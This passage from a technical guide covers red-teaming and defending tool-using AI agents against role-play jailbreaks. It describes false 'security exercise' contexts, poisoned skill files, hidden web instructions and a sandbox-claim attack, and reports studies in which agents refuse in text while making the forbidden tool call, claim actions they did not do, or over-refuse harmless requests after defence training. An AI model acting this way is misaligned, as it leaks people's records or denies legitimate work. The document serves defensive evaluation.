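p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.37 and n = 200, this gives 0.37 ± 0.07, or about 30% to 44%. For the fall in D, the tester sums p(1 − p)/n over all four cells before taking the square root, which gives 0.37 ± 0.09. The fall is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

The formula works badly for rates close to 0 or 1. If the agent had leaked nothing in 200 trials, the formula would give an absurd interval of zero width. A better rule of thumb in that case is that the true rate could be as high as 3/n, here 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker who can try 100 times would probably succeed at least once, so 200 clean trials are weak evidence that a public-facing agent is safe.

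The interval also assumes independent trials. If the tester wrote 20 stories and ran each ten times, the ten runs of one story will tend to come out alike. The effective number of trials is then roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per story and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 200 trials are worth about 36, and the interval widens to roughly 21% to 53%. More stories would therefore help more than more runs of the same ones. Gupta and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole groups of related prompts when they calculated their intervals.

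### What the attack success rate leaves out

Many papers report only the attack success rate, the last row of the table. Suppose the company in the example retrains its agent, and the tester then finds 4 leaks in 200 role-play trials instead of 74. The attack success rate has fallen from 37% to 2%, and the fix looks excellent by that measure alone.

Suppose the retrained agent also carries out only 60 of the 200 benign role-play requests, down from 184. Its D in role-play is then 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28, about half of what it was before the fix. The agent has mostly learned to refuse role-play requests. A company that handles sensitive records might accept that trade-off, but it should know about it.

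### LITMUS

In *LITMUS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) were unusually careful about the starting state and the scoring. They gave agents 117 instructions to do dangerous things on a real Linux computer, such as stop the service that handles remote logins or send an authentication token to an unknown mailbox. Their software restored the computer to a known condition before and after each test. One language model inspected the computer to judge whether the operation had happened. Another read only the instruction and the agent's final reply, and judged whether the agent claimed to have completed the operation.

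Six models ran the tests on OpenClaw, a platform for agents that operate a computer, and then on a second platform, Hermes Agent. The last two columns below show the OpenClaw results.

| Model | Carried out, OpenClaw | Carried out, Hermes | Claimed but not done | Done but not claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 71.5% | 75.5% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 69.8% | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.7% |
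| GPT-5.3-Codex | 58.1% | 34.5% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.0% | 70.9% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 55.8% | 76.1% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.6% | 46.7% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

The platform made a large difference. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out far fewer of the instructions on Hermes than on OpenClaw, while Qwen3.6-plus carried out far more. A company therefore has to test its own agent rather than rely on someone else's result for the same model.

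The two scores disagreed in 8–10% of cases on OpenClaw and 9–17% on Hermes. The errors went in both directions and roughly cancelled out, so the totals don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that tests based only on replies make agents look safer than they are. Scoring by replies alone would have changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's total from 40.6% to 42.4% and left DeepSeek-v3.2's at 71.5%. Reply-only scoring is wrong mainly on individual cases, which matters to someone who has to find out whether a particular record leaked.

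The cases in the last column are the most worrying, since Zhang and colleagues describe them as agents that refused in words after doing the damage. But the judge of replies gave the same label to a refusal and to an agreement that didn't confirm completion, so some of these agents may never have refused. Human annotators who checked 351 cases also disagreed with the judge of replies in 4.0% and with the judge of actions in 2.0%. Those error rates are about as large as the 3–5% in the column. The spam review shows that refusals of this kind happen, but LITMUS gives only a rough idea of how often.

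LITMUS also has no written policy about who may order what. Stopping the remote-login service could be sabotage or routine maintenance, depending on the computer. When an agent asked whether the user was sure, the simulated user said yes, so an attack counted as successful even if the agent checked before obeying. These rates are probably best read as measuring agents' willingness to carry out dangerous commands.

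### Role-play framing in LITMUS

Zhang and colleagues wrapped the same instructions in six kinds of attack. Two of them resemble the supervisor story, because they supply a false context in which the action is legitimate. One presents the conversation as an authorised security exercise, and the other claims that the system is being debugged. Two more plant a malicious skill file (a package of instructions that the agent loads), and the last two hide the instruction in a text file or a web page. On Hermes, two models carried out these shares of the instructions:

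| Attack | DeepSeek-v3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 46.7% |
| User claims a security exercise | 84.1% | 0.6% |
| User claims debugging | 79.5% | 1.7% |
| Skill file claims extra privileges | 82.1% | 64.1% |
| Skill file claims a safety test | 83.5% | 64.7% |
| Instruction hidden in a file | 80.3% | 36.5% |
| Instruction hidden on a web page | 83.2% | 30.8% |

DeepSeek-v3.2 already carried out three-quarters of the dangerous instructions without the false context, so it resembles the agent that never enforces its policy. Adding the context raised that rate by only a few points.

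The false context backfired with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues think that openly suspicious claims trigger the model's safety training, which is plausible. But every request in LITMUS is harmful, so nobody can tell from these results whether Claude was recognising dangerous commands or refusing anything that came with a claim about a security exercise. Testing a few harmless commands with the same false context, such as listing the files in a folder, would show which it was.

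A role-play prompt that claimed to be a safety test worked very well on Claude when it was in a skill file, but a similar prompt failed almost completely when it was in the user's message. The two texts differ, so placement may not be the only reason. Still, testers whose agents load skills or read customers' notes should try role-play prompts there as well as in the user's message.

### The same model in chat and as an agent

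Kumar and colleagues showed early on that a model's refusals in chat don't reliably predict its refusals as an agent. They wrote 100 harmful requests in two forms, one for a chatbot and one for an agent with a web browser. For example, the chatbot had to write an email persuading someone to reveal a social security number, and the agent had to write and send it. GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent.

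Agents built on other models of the time ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 and 11% for Claude 3 Opus to 67% for GPT-4 Turbo. Kumar and colleagues tested two simple explanations for the gap between agents and chat models by putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests and, separately, giving the chat models dummy tools. Neither change came close to reproducing the gap, although the long page did make Gemini 1.5 comply more. The researchers suspect that refusal training hardly covered agents' situations, which would be a case of mismatched generalisation.

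One of their attacks, which was close to a fictional scenario, told the agent it was in a sandbox, a sealed test environment where it could do anything. When they added this to the requests each agent had refused, the total rose from 74% to 94% for GPT-4o and from 22% to 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but stayed at 11% for Claude 3 Opus.

These models are old, so the 74% is not an estimate for any current agent, but the gap persists in newer models. In tests of six of them, Cartagena and Teixeira counted 219 cases in which an agent refused in its text but still made the forbidden tool call, even though the system text stressed safety. Shahriar and colleagues describe a similar gap in coding agents, citing an average rise of 1.6 times in attack success when developers put a model inside one.

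Gupta and colleagues measured the gap with a method that a company could copy. They wrote a chat version and a version with tools for each harmful request. Among the requests that a model refused in chat, they counted how many led to an unsafe tool call. They also wrote a third version with tools and jailbreak-style pressure.

| Model | Refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Of those, unsafe call under pressure |
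|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen's refusals in chat barely predicted whether it would make unsafe calls. Its rate of unsafe calls was 52% for requests it had refused in chat and about 62% for the rest. The second figure is inferred from its overall rate of 54%.

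Command R looks the safest partly because it seldom uses tools. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool for only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Without the benign requests, a reader would mistake its infrequent tool use for good judgement.

The versions with tools also mention those tools by name, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the setting from that of the wording. It also can't show the effect of role-play, because one of the four phrasings combines role-play with other justifications and the figures above pool all four. The pressured version is the closest to a test of framing, and it made two models worse and left the other three about the same.

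### When the agent lacks the facts

An agent can also break a policy because it lacks the facts the policy depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The assistant shares all three files in it. One has the harmless title "Team Reference Sheet" but contains planning information that only HR and managers may see, and nothing in the file list shows this.

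Wu and Gong built 60 cases like this and 60 permitted ones with similar actions, and reviewed by hand what five models did. In the first condition, the system text told the models to be fast and proactive and to avoid unnecessary questions, and they broke the hidden policy in 286 of 300 risky runs (95.3%). When Wu and Gong added the organisation's general rules to the system text, violations fell to 122 of 300 (40.7%). The violation rate fell to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but was still 85% for GPT-5.4 nano.

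The rules did not say which file was restricted or which contact had left the company, so the models still had to guess. Some of the improvement may come from general caution. On the permitted cases, Wu and Gong counted only violations, so a model that refused to share anything would have scored perfectly, and D can't be calculated from their results.

None of this is semantic blindness. The users were honest, there was no role-play, and an agent can't act on a distinction it has no way to make. But the two failures look identical in a log, because in both a record went to the wrong person. A tester can tell them apart by supplying the missing fact and rerunning the test. For the records agent, this means putting the verified customer's number and the file owner's number side by side in the system text. The violation rates below are invented.

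| Agent | Plain, fact withheld | Plain, fact supplied | Role-play, fact supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks information | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Semantically blind | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Never enforces the policy | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The first agent needs better data. The second had the fact available but stopped using it in role-play. Neither the fact nor the framing affects the third.

When the agent has to look the fact up, role-play may stop it from doing so. In a supervisor story, for example, the agent may skip its usual identity check because a supervisor wouldn't need one, and so never see a fact that was available to it. The tester can spot the missing check in the log of tool calls, then compare these trials with role-play trials in which the fact is already in the system text. If the leaks stop in the second set, the story worked by making the agent skip the check. This still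 counts as semantic blindness, since role-play caused the loss of discrimination, but the developer can fix it by making the check compulsory.

### When the judge is wrong

Testers often ask another language model to judge the transcript when no log can show what happened. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) found in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* that the choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of attack. I-GCG, a refinement of the token-level GCG attack, had a success rate of 6% with one judge and 88% with another.

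Some of the attacks may have actually gone better than others, which would explain part of the difference, because the judge that scored them also took part in them and each figure therefore comes from a separate run. But Davis and colleagues also found large scoring errors on fixed, human-labelled responses. A crude method that looks for a standard refusal phrase at the start of the reply counted every incoherent answer as a success.

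In their alternative, the *semantic reconstruction game*, a language model sees only the response and writes the request that the response would answer. Another model call generates five decoys, which resemble the original request but differ in meaning. The judge then compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and picks the one that matches the original, or neither. The response counts as a successful jailbreak only if the judge picks the reconstruction in most of the five comparisons.

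The game's average error on three kinds of refusal was at most 0.012, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (always wrong). A direct yes-or-no judge had errors of 0.08–0.14 on the same responses. The game did much worse on responses that actually fulfilled the request, so it tends to miss successful attacks. Its error on substantive answers was 0.43, compared with 0.62 for the direct judge. Davis and colleagues say that nobody should use the game alone to certify a model as safe. They tested only judges with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and only on single text replies.

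The game is a poor fit for the records agent because the judge has instructions to ignore who is asking and what role anyone is playing. That is sensible for a request that would be harmful from anybody, but whether disclosing the address is a violation depends on who is asking. Searching the outgoing messages for the stranger's address is simpler and much more reliable.

If a tester does need a judge, people should label a sample of the transcripts to measure its errors. Let s be the share of real violations that it catches and f the share of innocent runs that it flags. The rate it reports, q, and the true rate, v, are related by

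q = s·v + f·(1 − v), so v = (q − f) / (s − f)

Davis and colleagues use an equation of the same form to work out how often the game's reconstructions are correct. If a judge with s = 0.80 and f = 0.03 had produced the counts in the worked example, the true role-play violation rate would be about 44% instead of 37%, and the true plain rate would be about zero instead of 3%.

The sample should include transcripts from every cell. A judge may catch most leaks in ordinary prose but miss them when the agent answers in character, or it may mistake a pretend disclosure for a real one. If the judge's errors differ between plain and role-play trials, they can create a false drop in D or hide a real one.

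### What published results can and can't predict

Developers publish safety results for their own models, usually in a document called a system card, but the figures are often for attacks other than role-play by the user. For example, *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites figures from Anthropic for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in web pages, against a browser agent. When the attacker had several tries, these attacks succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

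The same model did very differently in other tests:

| Test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection in a browser, tested by Anthropic | 1.3% of scenarios |
| Dangerous plain commands on OpenClaw | 40.6% |
| Dangerous commands on Hermes, user claims a security exercise | 0.6% |
| Dangerous commands on Hermes, skill file claims a safety test | 64.7% |
| Hidden-policy cases, with general rules in the prompt | 25.0% |

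Nobody could have predicted the other rows from the first. A published figure is useful for measuring this failure only if it comes from role-play prompts given to an agent with tools, and the developer also reports how often the agent carried out harmless requests framed the same way.

Results from small open models need similar caution. The gap between refusing in text and refusing in action does seem to occur across many models. Gupta and colleagues found it in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports it in other small open models, and Cartagena and Teixeira found it in larger commercial ones. But the size of the gap varies between models and doesn't depend in any simple way on the number of parameters. Among the five models that Gupta and colleagues tested, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen had by far the largest gap and the 7-billion-parameter Command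 R had the smallest.

The effect of role-play carries over less well. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, professional personas and scenarios nearly eliminated refusals in models of up to 14 billion parameters. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, a fake security exercise had the opposite effect. The two studies used different wrappers, tasks and models, so model size may not explain the difference. A tester should use the small-model studies to find wrappers to try, but measure the rates on the company's own agent, and measure them again each time the provider updates the model.

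## Which defences to use and what each one misses

A company whose agent leaks in such a test can filter messages before the model reads them, change the model's training or instructions, run a monitor alongside the agent, or check each tool call before it takes effect. Some of these defences help mainly with recognition failures, where the model misses the violation, and others with action failures, where it recognises the violation but goes ahead. A company that rents its model usually can't tell which failure it has, so it should prefer defences that work for both.

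### Filters on incoming messages

A filter checks the customer's message first and blocks it if it looks like an attack. A blocked message never reaches the model, so this would stop a leak whichever failure the model has. But the filter has to recognise the attack itself, usually with less information than the model has.

Pratap and colleagues audited five filters designed mainly to stop token-level attacks. They used 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, including personas and invented scenarios, and six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

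| Filter | How it works | Attack success, average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Scrambles a tenth of the characters in ten copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end of the prompt and checks what remains | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven copies | 10.7% |
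| Semantic Smoothing | Rewords the prompt seven times and takes a vote | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Looks for text that a reference model finds improbable | 11.5% |

SmoothLLM scrambles characters in the prompt because a gibberish suffix stops working if a few of them change, but a role-play prompt involving a supervisor keeps its meaning after a few typos. Erase-and-Check relies on a deletion exposing a plainly harmful request, but deleting up to half of each prompt left the attack success rate at 13.2%. Semantic Smoothing preserves the prompt's meaning, which is what makes a fluent attack effective. Self-Denoised Smoothing has a similar problem, since a model that fills the gaps in a story tends to restore the same story. The perplexity measure flagged no prompts in 3,000 runs.

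The averages mostly reflect two of the six models, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. Without any filter, Phi-4 complied with 24 of the 100 prompts and Granite 4.1 with 56, while the other four models refused them all. Choosing one of those four would have reduced compliance more than any filter did. With SmoothLLM, Phi-4's compliance rate rose from 24% to 38%, and Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences sometimes make a model less safe.

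That may be right, but the data are noisy. Gemma 4 complied with none of the prompts when it had no filter and with 5% when it had the perplexity filter. That filter can block a prompt but can't alter it, so the rise must have come from chance or a mistake by the judge. Differences of a few points elsewhere in the audit probably don't mean much either.

Pratap and colleagues also tested a monitor that scores a conversation after each of four turns, against attackers who spread a harmful request over those turns. The attackers succeeded in 42.1% of 6,000 conversations, and DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-turn prompt, complied in 75.7% of its conversations. The monitor flagged only 12.1% of the successful attacks and 15.1% of the other conversations. Those others appear to be failed attacks, so the second figure doesn't show how often the monitor would flag ordinary chats. The researchers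 didn't test the five filters on harmless requests, so the audit has no over-refusal rate for them.

When a customer asks the records agent for a file by number, even a better filter of the same type could not determine from the request whether the file is hers or a stranger's, because the wording can be the same.

### Why most alarms would be false

Attacks are rare among ordinary requests, and this makes even an accurate filter hard to use. Suppose the company receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are violating. A filter catches 95% of the violating ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. (These figures are invented, and they are far better than anything in the audit.) It then raises 95 correct alarms and 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 false ones, so the share of alarms that are correct is

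95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

If the filter blocks every request it flags, the company turns away about 21 honest customers for each attack it stops, and five attacks still get through. For half of its alarms to be correct, the filter could flag only about one permitted request in a thousand.

The 2% false-alarm rate might also fall entirely on one kind of customer. If 2% of permitted requests involve role-play, a filter could reach that rate by flagging all of them and no other permitted requests. The overall rate would look modest, but customers who wanted role-play, such as an invoice written in a captain's voice, would never get it.

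A filter like this can still help decide which requests deserve a closer look. A flagged request is about 45 times as likely to be a violation as one picked at random, which would justify a slower, more careful check but not an automatic refusal.

### What defence training can teach by accident

Training could teach a model to recognise violations it now misses, or to act on those it already recognises. It can also teach the model what attacks tend to look like, which is easier to learn but much less useful.

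Research from January 2026 found that models trained to resist prompt injection rejected harmless tasks up to 90% of the time when the task came late in the prompt, compared with less than 10% before. Inserting a single word common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%. Accuracy fell by up to 40% on topics unlike the training data.

The damage can be worse in agents. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave 97 harmless multi-step tasks to agents built on two small models, with and without defence training. The defences were StruQ, which trains a model to treat marked-off data differently from instructions, and SecAlign, which trains it to prefer safe responses over unsafe ones. They also measured how often each model refused harmless technical text, such as advice on bypassing a certificate check on a test machine.

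| Model | Valid first action | Tasks completed | Harmless technical text refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no defence training | 96.9% | 86.6% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B with StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B with SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral-7B, no defence training | 97.9% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B with StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% | 54.5% |
| Mistral-7B with SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% | 36.1% |

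The agents took their first action before they had read any outside text, so hostile content can't explain the failures at that point. With StruQ the first action was usually malformed, and with SecAlign it was a refusal nearly half the time. Some agents recovered when the software let them retry. Llama with StruQ still finished 80% of its tasks, but Mistral with SecAlign finished almost none.

One group of attacks in the study resembles role-play. The attacker gives an indirect pretext, such as writing a novel that needs realistic dialogue about hacking. These prompts got past Llama-3-8B 22% of the time without defence training, 73% with SecAlign and 78% with StruQ. But Li and Zhao built this test set to expose the defences' weaknesses, so the increase is probably much larger than it would be on a neutral sample. Both defences are also designed to resist instructions hidden in data, not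 stories the user tells.

Defence training doesn't always do this much damage. Meta's own version of SecAlign, on the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B, produced a valid first action 94.8% of the time and completed 85.6% of the tasks. A company that buys or builds a defence-trained model should therefore test it on the company's ordinary tasks before testing it against attacks.

### Training a model to consider consequences

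Wu and colleagues concluded that models react to alarming or innocent wording instead of to outcomes, so they built a training set, CS-Chain-4k, to correct this. It has 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts. A large model answered each one after reasoning about what would happen if somebody used the answer, and a classifier checked that the answers were safe. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on this set and, for comparison, trained other copies on answers with general safety reasoning and on answers with no reasoning.

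The table shows results on the two misleading conditions of CB-Bench. The last column is the equivalent of D, the share of harmless requests answered minus the share of dangerous requests answered.

| Extra training | Dangerous requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 26.0% | 13.4 points |
| Answers without reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% | 16.4 points |
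| Answers with general safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 25.5 points |
| Answers with reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% | 30.1 points |

The training more than doubled the model's initially low ability to tell the two kinds apart. It also doubled over-refusal, so the trained model refused more than half of the harmless requests. Training on answers alone cut jailbreaks slightly further, but nearly all of that reduction came from refusing more requests of every kind. Mistral-7B showed much the same pattern.

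The advantage of consequences over general safety reasoning is less certain. The consequence examples apparently came from a larger model than the general ones did, so the extra five points might be due to better examples.

On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, the trained Qwen model answered 70.6%, up from 65.6%. XSTest includes questions such as how to kill a computer process, which seem easier to recognise as harmless than CB-Bench's questions with a sinister backstory. Measured over-refusal therefore depends heavily on which harmless requests the tester chooses. For a company, the most relevant requests are those its own customers make.

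CS-Chain-4k seems to work mainly on action failure, since a probe could already read the outcome from Qwen2.5-7B's internal state before the training. Writing the consequence down may give it more influence over the answer. That would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that a written BLOCK affected agents' choices of action far more than an internal judgement did. But Wu and colleagues tested only text answers, not tool calls. Their closest test to role-play was persuasive rewording, where compliance fell from 72.8% to 35.3%.

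Wu and colleagues estimated how much each part of a request contributed to the answer, and found that the training had shifted the model's reliance from the background sentence to the question. This helps when the background is a distracting story, but a model that has learned to discount context might also discount the login record, which determines whether the records agent should permit a request. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

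### Refusing in character

MD-Shield is the only defence here built for role-play. Qin and colleagues developed it after finding that models identified a harm in their reasoning and then complied to stay in character. They had GPT-4 rewrite cases in which a model had complied. In the new reasoning, the character feels the pull to comply, checks whether the harm would be real, and rejects loyalty to the role as an excuse. The character then refuses in its own voice, so a thief might decline out of professional pride. If the request is harmful only inside the fiction, such as a request for a magic spell, the character complies.

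They trained Qwen3-8B on only 180 of these examples, mixed with some harmless role-play. A judge also scored *role fidelity* from 0 to 1, based on whether the answer kept the character's manner and values and stayed in character under pressure. Each cell below gives attack success, then role fidelity.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | MD-Shield | STAR-1 | RealSafe-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases, familiar characters | 25.8%, 0.95 | 8.6%, 0.98 | 10.9%, 0.96 | 5.0%, 0.93 |
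| New characters | 7.8%, 0.97 | 4.4%, 0.94 | 3.3%, 0.96 | 3.3%, 0.94 |
| Role-play part of SORRY-Bench | 6.6%, 0.92 | 2.3%, 0.91 | 2.7%, 0.43 | 5.2%, 0.70 |

STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 are models that other researchers trained on general safety reasoning. RealSafe-R1 resisted more attacks than MD-Shield in the first two tests. MD-Shield's advantage is clearest on SORRY-Bench, an outside benchmark, where the other models often stopped playing the character. The result for new characters is weak evidence because the test had only 16 of them, with about five tasks each, so the fall from 7.8% to 4.4% is a difference of roughly three cases.

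The training addresses an action failure directly, but how much over-refusal it causes is unknown. A high fidelity score doesn't rule out over-refusal, because an agent could refuse every request in a convincing captain's voice and still score very well. A tester would have to run the benign role-play requests to measure it.

Prompting helped less. SafePath, which starts the model's reasoning with a short safety reminder, did slightly worse than no defence on new cases, at 33.0%. Qin and colleagues also told Llama-3.1-8B to look for moral justifications in its own reasoning and refute them, which cut attack success from 44.3% to 35.5%. Such an instruction is easy to add and worth having, but if staying in character leads a model to ignore other instructions, it may ignore this one too.

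### Monitors that read internal states

A monitor follows the whole interaction, including tool calls, so it has more evidence than a message filter. The usual choice is a *guard model*, a separate language model that reads a record of the interaction and labels it safe or unsafe. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) found that existing guard models perform poorly on agents, and that reading a guard model's internal states works better than reading its labels.

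Jiao and Anderson built pairs of records with identical messages and final tool calls. In each pair, one record lacked part of the description of the tool that the agent called, which made the call unsafe. Three guard models scored the unsafe record higher no more often than chance, but a simple readout of their activations ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly. When they made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, the readout was close to chance, as it should be. The guards therefore had something like an action failure, because their activations contained the distinction but it did not affect their verdicts.

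Harmful content and unsafe tool use also followed nearly unrelated directions in the activations. A monitor that detects weapon recipes well may therefore be poor at detecting an unauthorised look-up, which is the failure that matters for the records agent.

Jiao and Anderson's monitor, TACIT, passes the complete record through an unmodified language model and trains a small classifier on the activations. They scored it by macro-F1. For one class, with TP correct detections, FP false alarms and FN misses,

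F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

and macro-F1 is the average of this score for the unsafe class and for the safe class.

| Training and test data | Best open guard model | TACIT, simple probe | TACIT, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training includes examples from all six benchmarks | 62.3 | 80.7 | 86.2 |
| Training leaves out the benchmark used for the test | 61.1 | 62.6 | 65.7 |

The second row is the better guide to a company's own agent, whose records won't exactly match any benchmark. In that row, the advantage is fewer than 5 points, down from about 24. Macro-F1 also combines misses with false alarms, so these figures don't measure how many honest customers the monitor would interrupt, and they don't separate out role-play. If a score of 62.6 or 65.7 comes with a false-alarm rate of even a few percent, the base-rate problem still fully applies.

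TACIT reads the activations of its own model, not the agent's, so it can be used with a rented agent. It needs only about 40 milliseconds per record. But without the agent's activations, it can't detect an action failure by finding that the agent itself recognised the attack. Instead, a second model tries to recognise the attack, and the supervisor story might mislead that model too. In these tests TACIT also judged complete records, by which time an address would already have been sent. To prevent a leak, it would have to judge the unfinished record before each tool call, and its accuracy there is unknown.

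### Checking each tool call

The remaining defence controls what the model can do without trying to change its judgement. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools. For each proposed tool call, the program works out what kind of action it is, what it would affect, and which piece of text prompted it. It then checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy authorises that action. The agent may use information from web pages, files and tool results, but these sources can't authorise an action.

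Depending on the answer, AIRGuard allows the call, asks the user, runs it in isolation, blocks it or takes an intermediate step. It also estimates the risk of sensitive calls, but a low estimate can't make up for missing authority. It keeps a log of earlier actions so it can react to suspicious sequences, such as reading a password and then contacting an outside server.

Qin, Zhuang and colleagues tested whether an instruction could replace the full AIRGuard program. They gave GPT-5.4-mini the AIRGuard policy as text and, separately, ran the full program, using 100 malicious tasks and 50 useful ones.

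| GPT-5.4-mini | Attacks succeeded | Useful tasks completed | Clear over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 86% | 0% |
| Policy in the prompt only | 17% | 86% | 0% |
| Separate check of each tool call | 4% | 75% | 6% |

With 100 attacks, a fall from 22% to 17% could easily be chance. The fall to 4% is far too large for that. The loss of useful work amounts to only five or six tasks, but every model that the researchers tested lost a similar share or more:

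| Model | Attacks, before and after | Useful tasks, before and after | Useful tasks minus attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% | 64 → 71 points |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27% → 3% | 90% → 78% | 63 → 75 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% | 76 → 70 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% | 83 → 71 points |

The last column only approximates D, because the useful tasks don't match the malicious ones. By that measure, the check made both Claude models worse, because it reduced useful work by 18 points and successful attacks by only 12 or 6. But if a leaked record does a company far more harm than a failed task, cutting Sonnet's rate of successful attacks from 7% to 1% could be worth the 18 points.

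How much a defence reduces useful work also depends on the kind of task. On a second benchmark, which tests attacks through installed skills, AIRGuard cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex from 63.7% to 9.9%, and the agent completed 94% of useful tasks with or without it. Two other runtime defences, ARGUS and MELON, generally reduced useful work more than AIRGuard did on the first benchmark, and less or about the same on the second.

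AIRGuard still depends partly on recognising risky actions. On the second benchmark, it let through 17 attacks on the two GPT models, and in 11 of those it failed to identify the decisive action as risky. An agent's permissions on that benchmark are broad and vary with the task, so some part of the program has to interpret what the task requires.

Qin, Zhuang and colleagues count the user's task among the things that can authorise an action, and that needs to change for the records agent. They distinguish their problem from jailbreaks, and their typical attacker plants text in a file or web page. In the supervisor story, the user is the attacker, so a check that treated her request as authority would approve the release of the address. For this agent, authority must come only from the login record and the company's list of permissions, not from anything the customer types.

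### What a permission check cannot judge

Other systems leave out interpretation of the request entirely. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes one that reduces each proposed tool call to a standard form, with fields such as who is acting, on what, and with which operation. A fixed rule then decides:

execute A only if B(A, P, S) = PERMIT

Here A is the action in its standard form, P is the set of policies, S is the current state of the system, and B is the decision function. B can also deny the action or defer it to a person. The same A, P and S always give the same decision. If the check breaks down, the action doesn't run.

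A permission check is effective against semantic blindness because converting a request to standard form discards the prompt and the agent's justification. A request for a stranger's address takes the same form whether it came from a plain question or a long role-play scene with a supervisor, so the check can't treat the two differently. The outcome is also the same whether the model missed the violation or ignored it.

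The check works only if the right program fills in each field. The company's software has to take the field for who is acting from the login session. If the model fills it in instead, an agent following a role-play prompt may enter "supervisor", and the check will approve the request as a supervisor's.

Fatmi states that Faramesh does not check whether an intention is correct or interpret what a request means. Doing so would end the guarantee that the same action always gets the same decision. Such a check enforces permissions but can't detect when a permitted action serves a bad purpose. Suppose the customer has the agent play a gangster and send a threatening message to an address she already knows. If the policy lets her send messages, the check approves it. The check also doesn't cover harmful text in the chat, since writing text requires no tool call.

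The evidence for Faramesh comes from its developer, who tested its speed and whether calls could bypass its check. Half of the decisions took under 2.3 milliseconds, and the system rejected all 10,000 direct calls that lacked a permit. These results suggest the mechanism is practical, but they don't show how much useful work an agent loses under a given policy. That loss depends on how well the company writes the policy.

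### Defences for the records agent

The records agent is unusually easy to protect, because a program can enforce its main rule. The look-up tool should take the customer's number from the login session and return a file only if the owner's number matches. The model shouldn't be able to supply or change the session number. Even if the supervisor story convinces the model, the tool still won't return another customer's file.

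No study has tested these defences on the four requests, so the entries below are inferences from how each defence works. "Right" means the defence would let a permitted request through or stop a violating one.

| Defence | Own invoice, plain | Own invoice, captain's voice | Stranger's address, plain | Stranger's address, supervisor story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level filter | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
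| Filter that blocks role-play | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| CS-Chain-4k | Probably right | Probably right, with more refusals | Probably right | Uncertain |
| MD-Shield | Probably right | Uncertain | Probably right | Better than before, but not reliable |
| Internal-state monitor | Probably right | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Permission check in the look-up tool | Right | Right | Right | Right |

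The permission check gets all four right because it doesn't depend on the framing. But an agent that over-refuses, or chats instead of calling the tool, will still fail the second request, so the company should also choose a model that handles harmless role-play well. It should also check what the agent does when the database denies a request, because an agent that stays in character might invent an address, and a customer might believe it.

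The company should apply the same rule to every other way a record could reach the model, such as shared memory or notes from earlier conversations. If a stranger's address is already in the agent's context, the look-up tool can't protect it.

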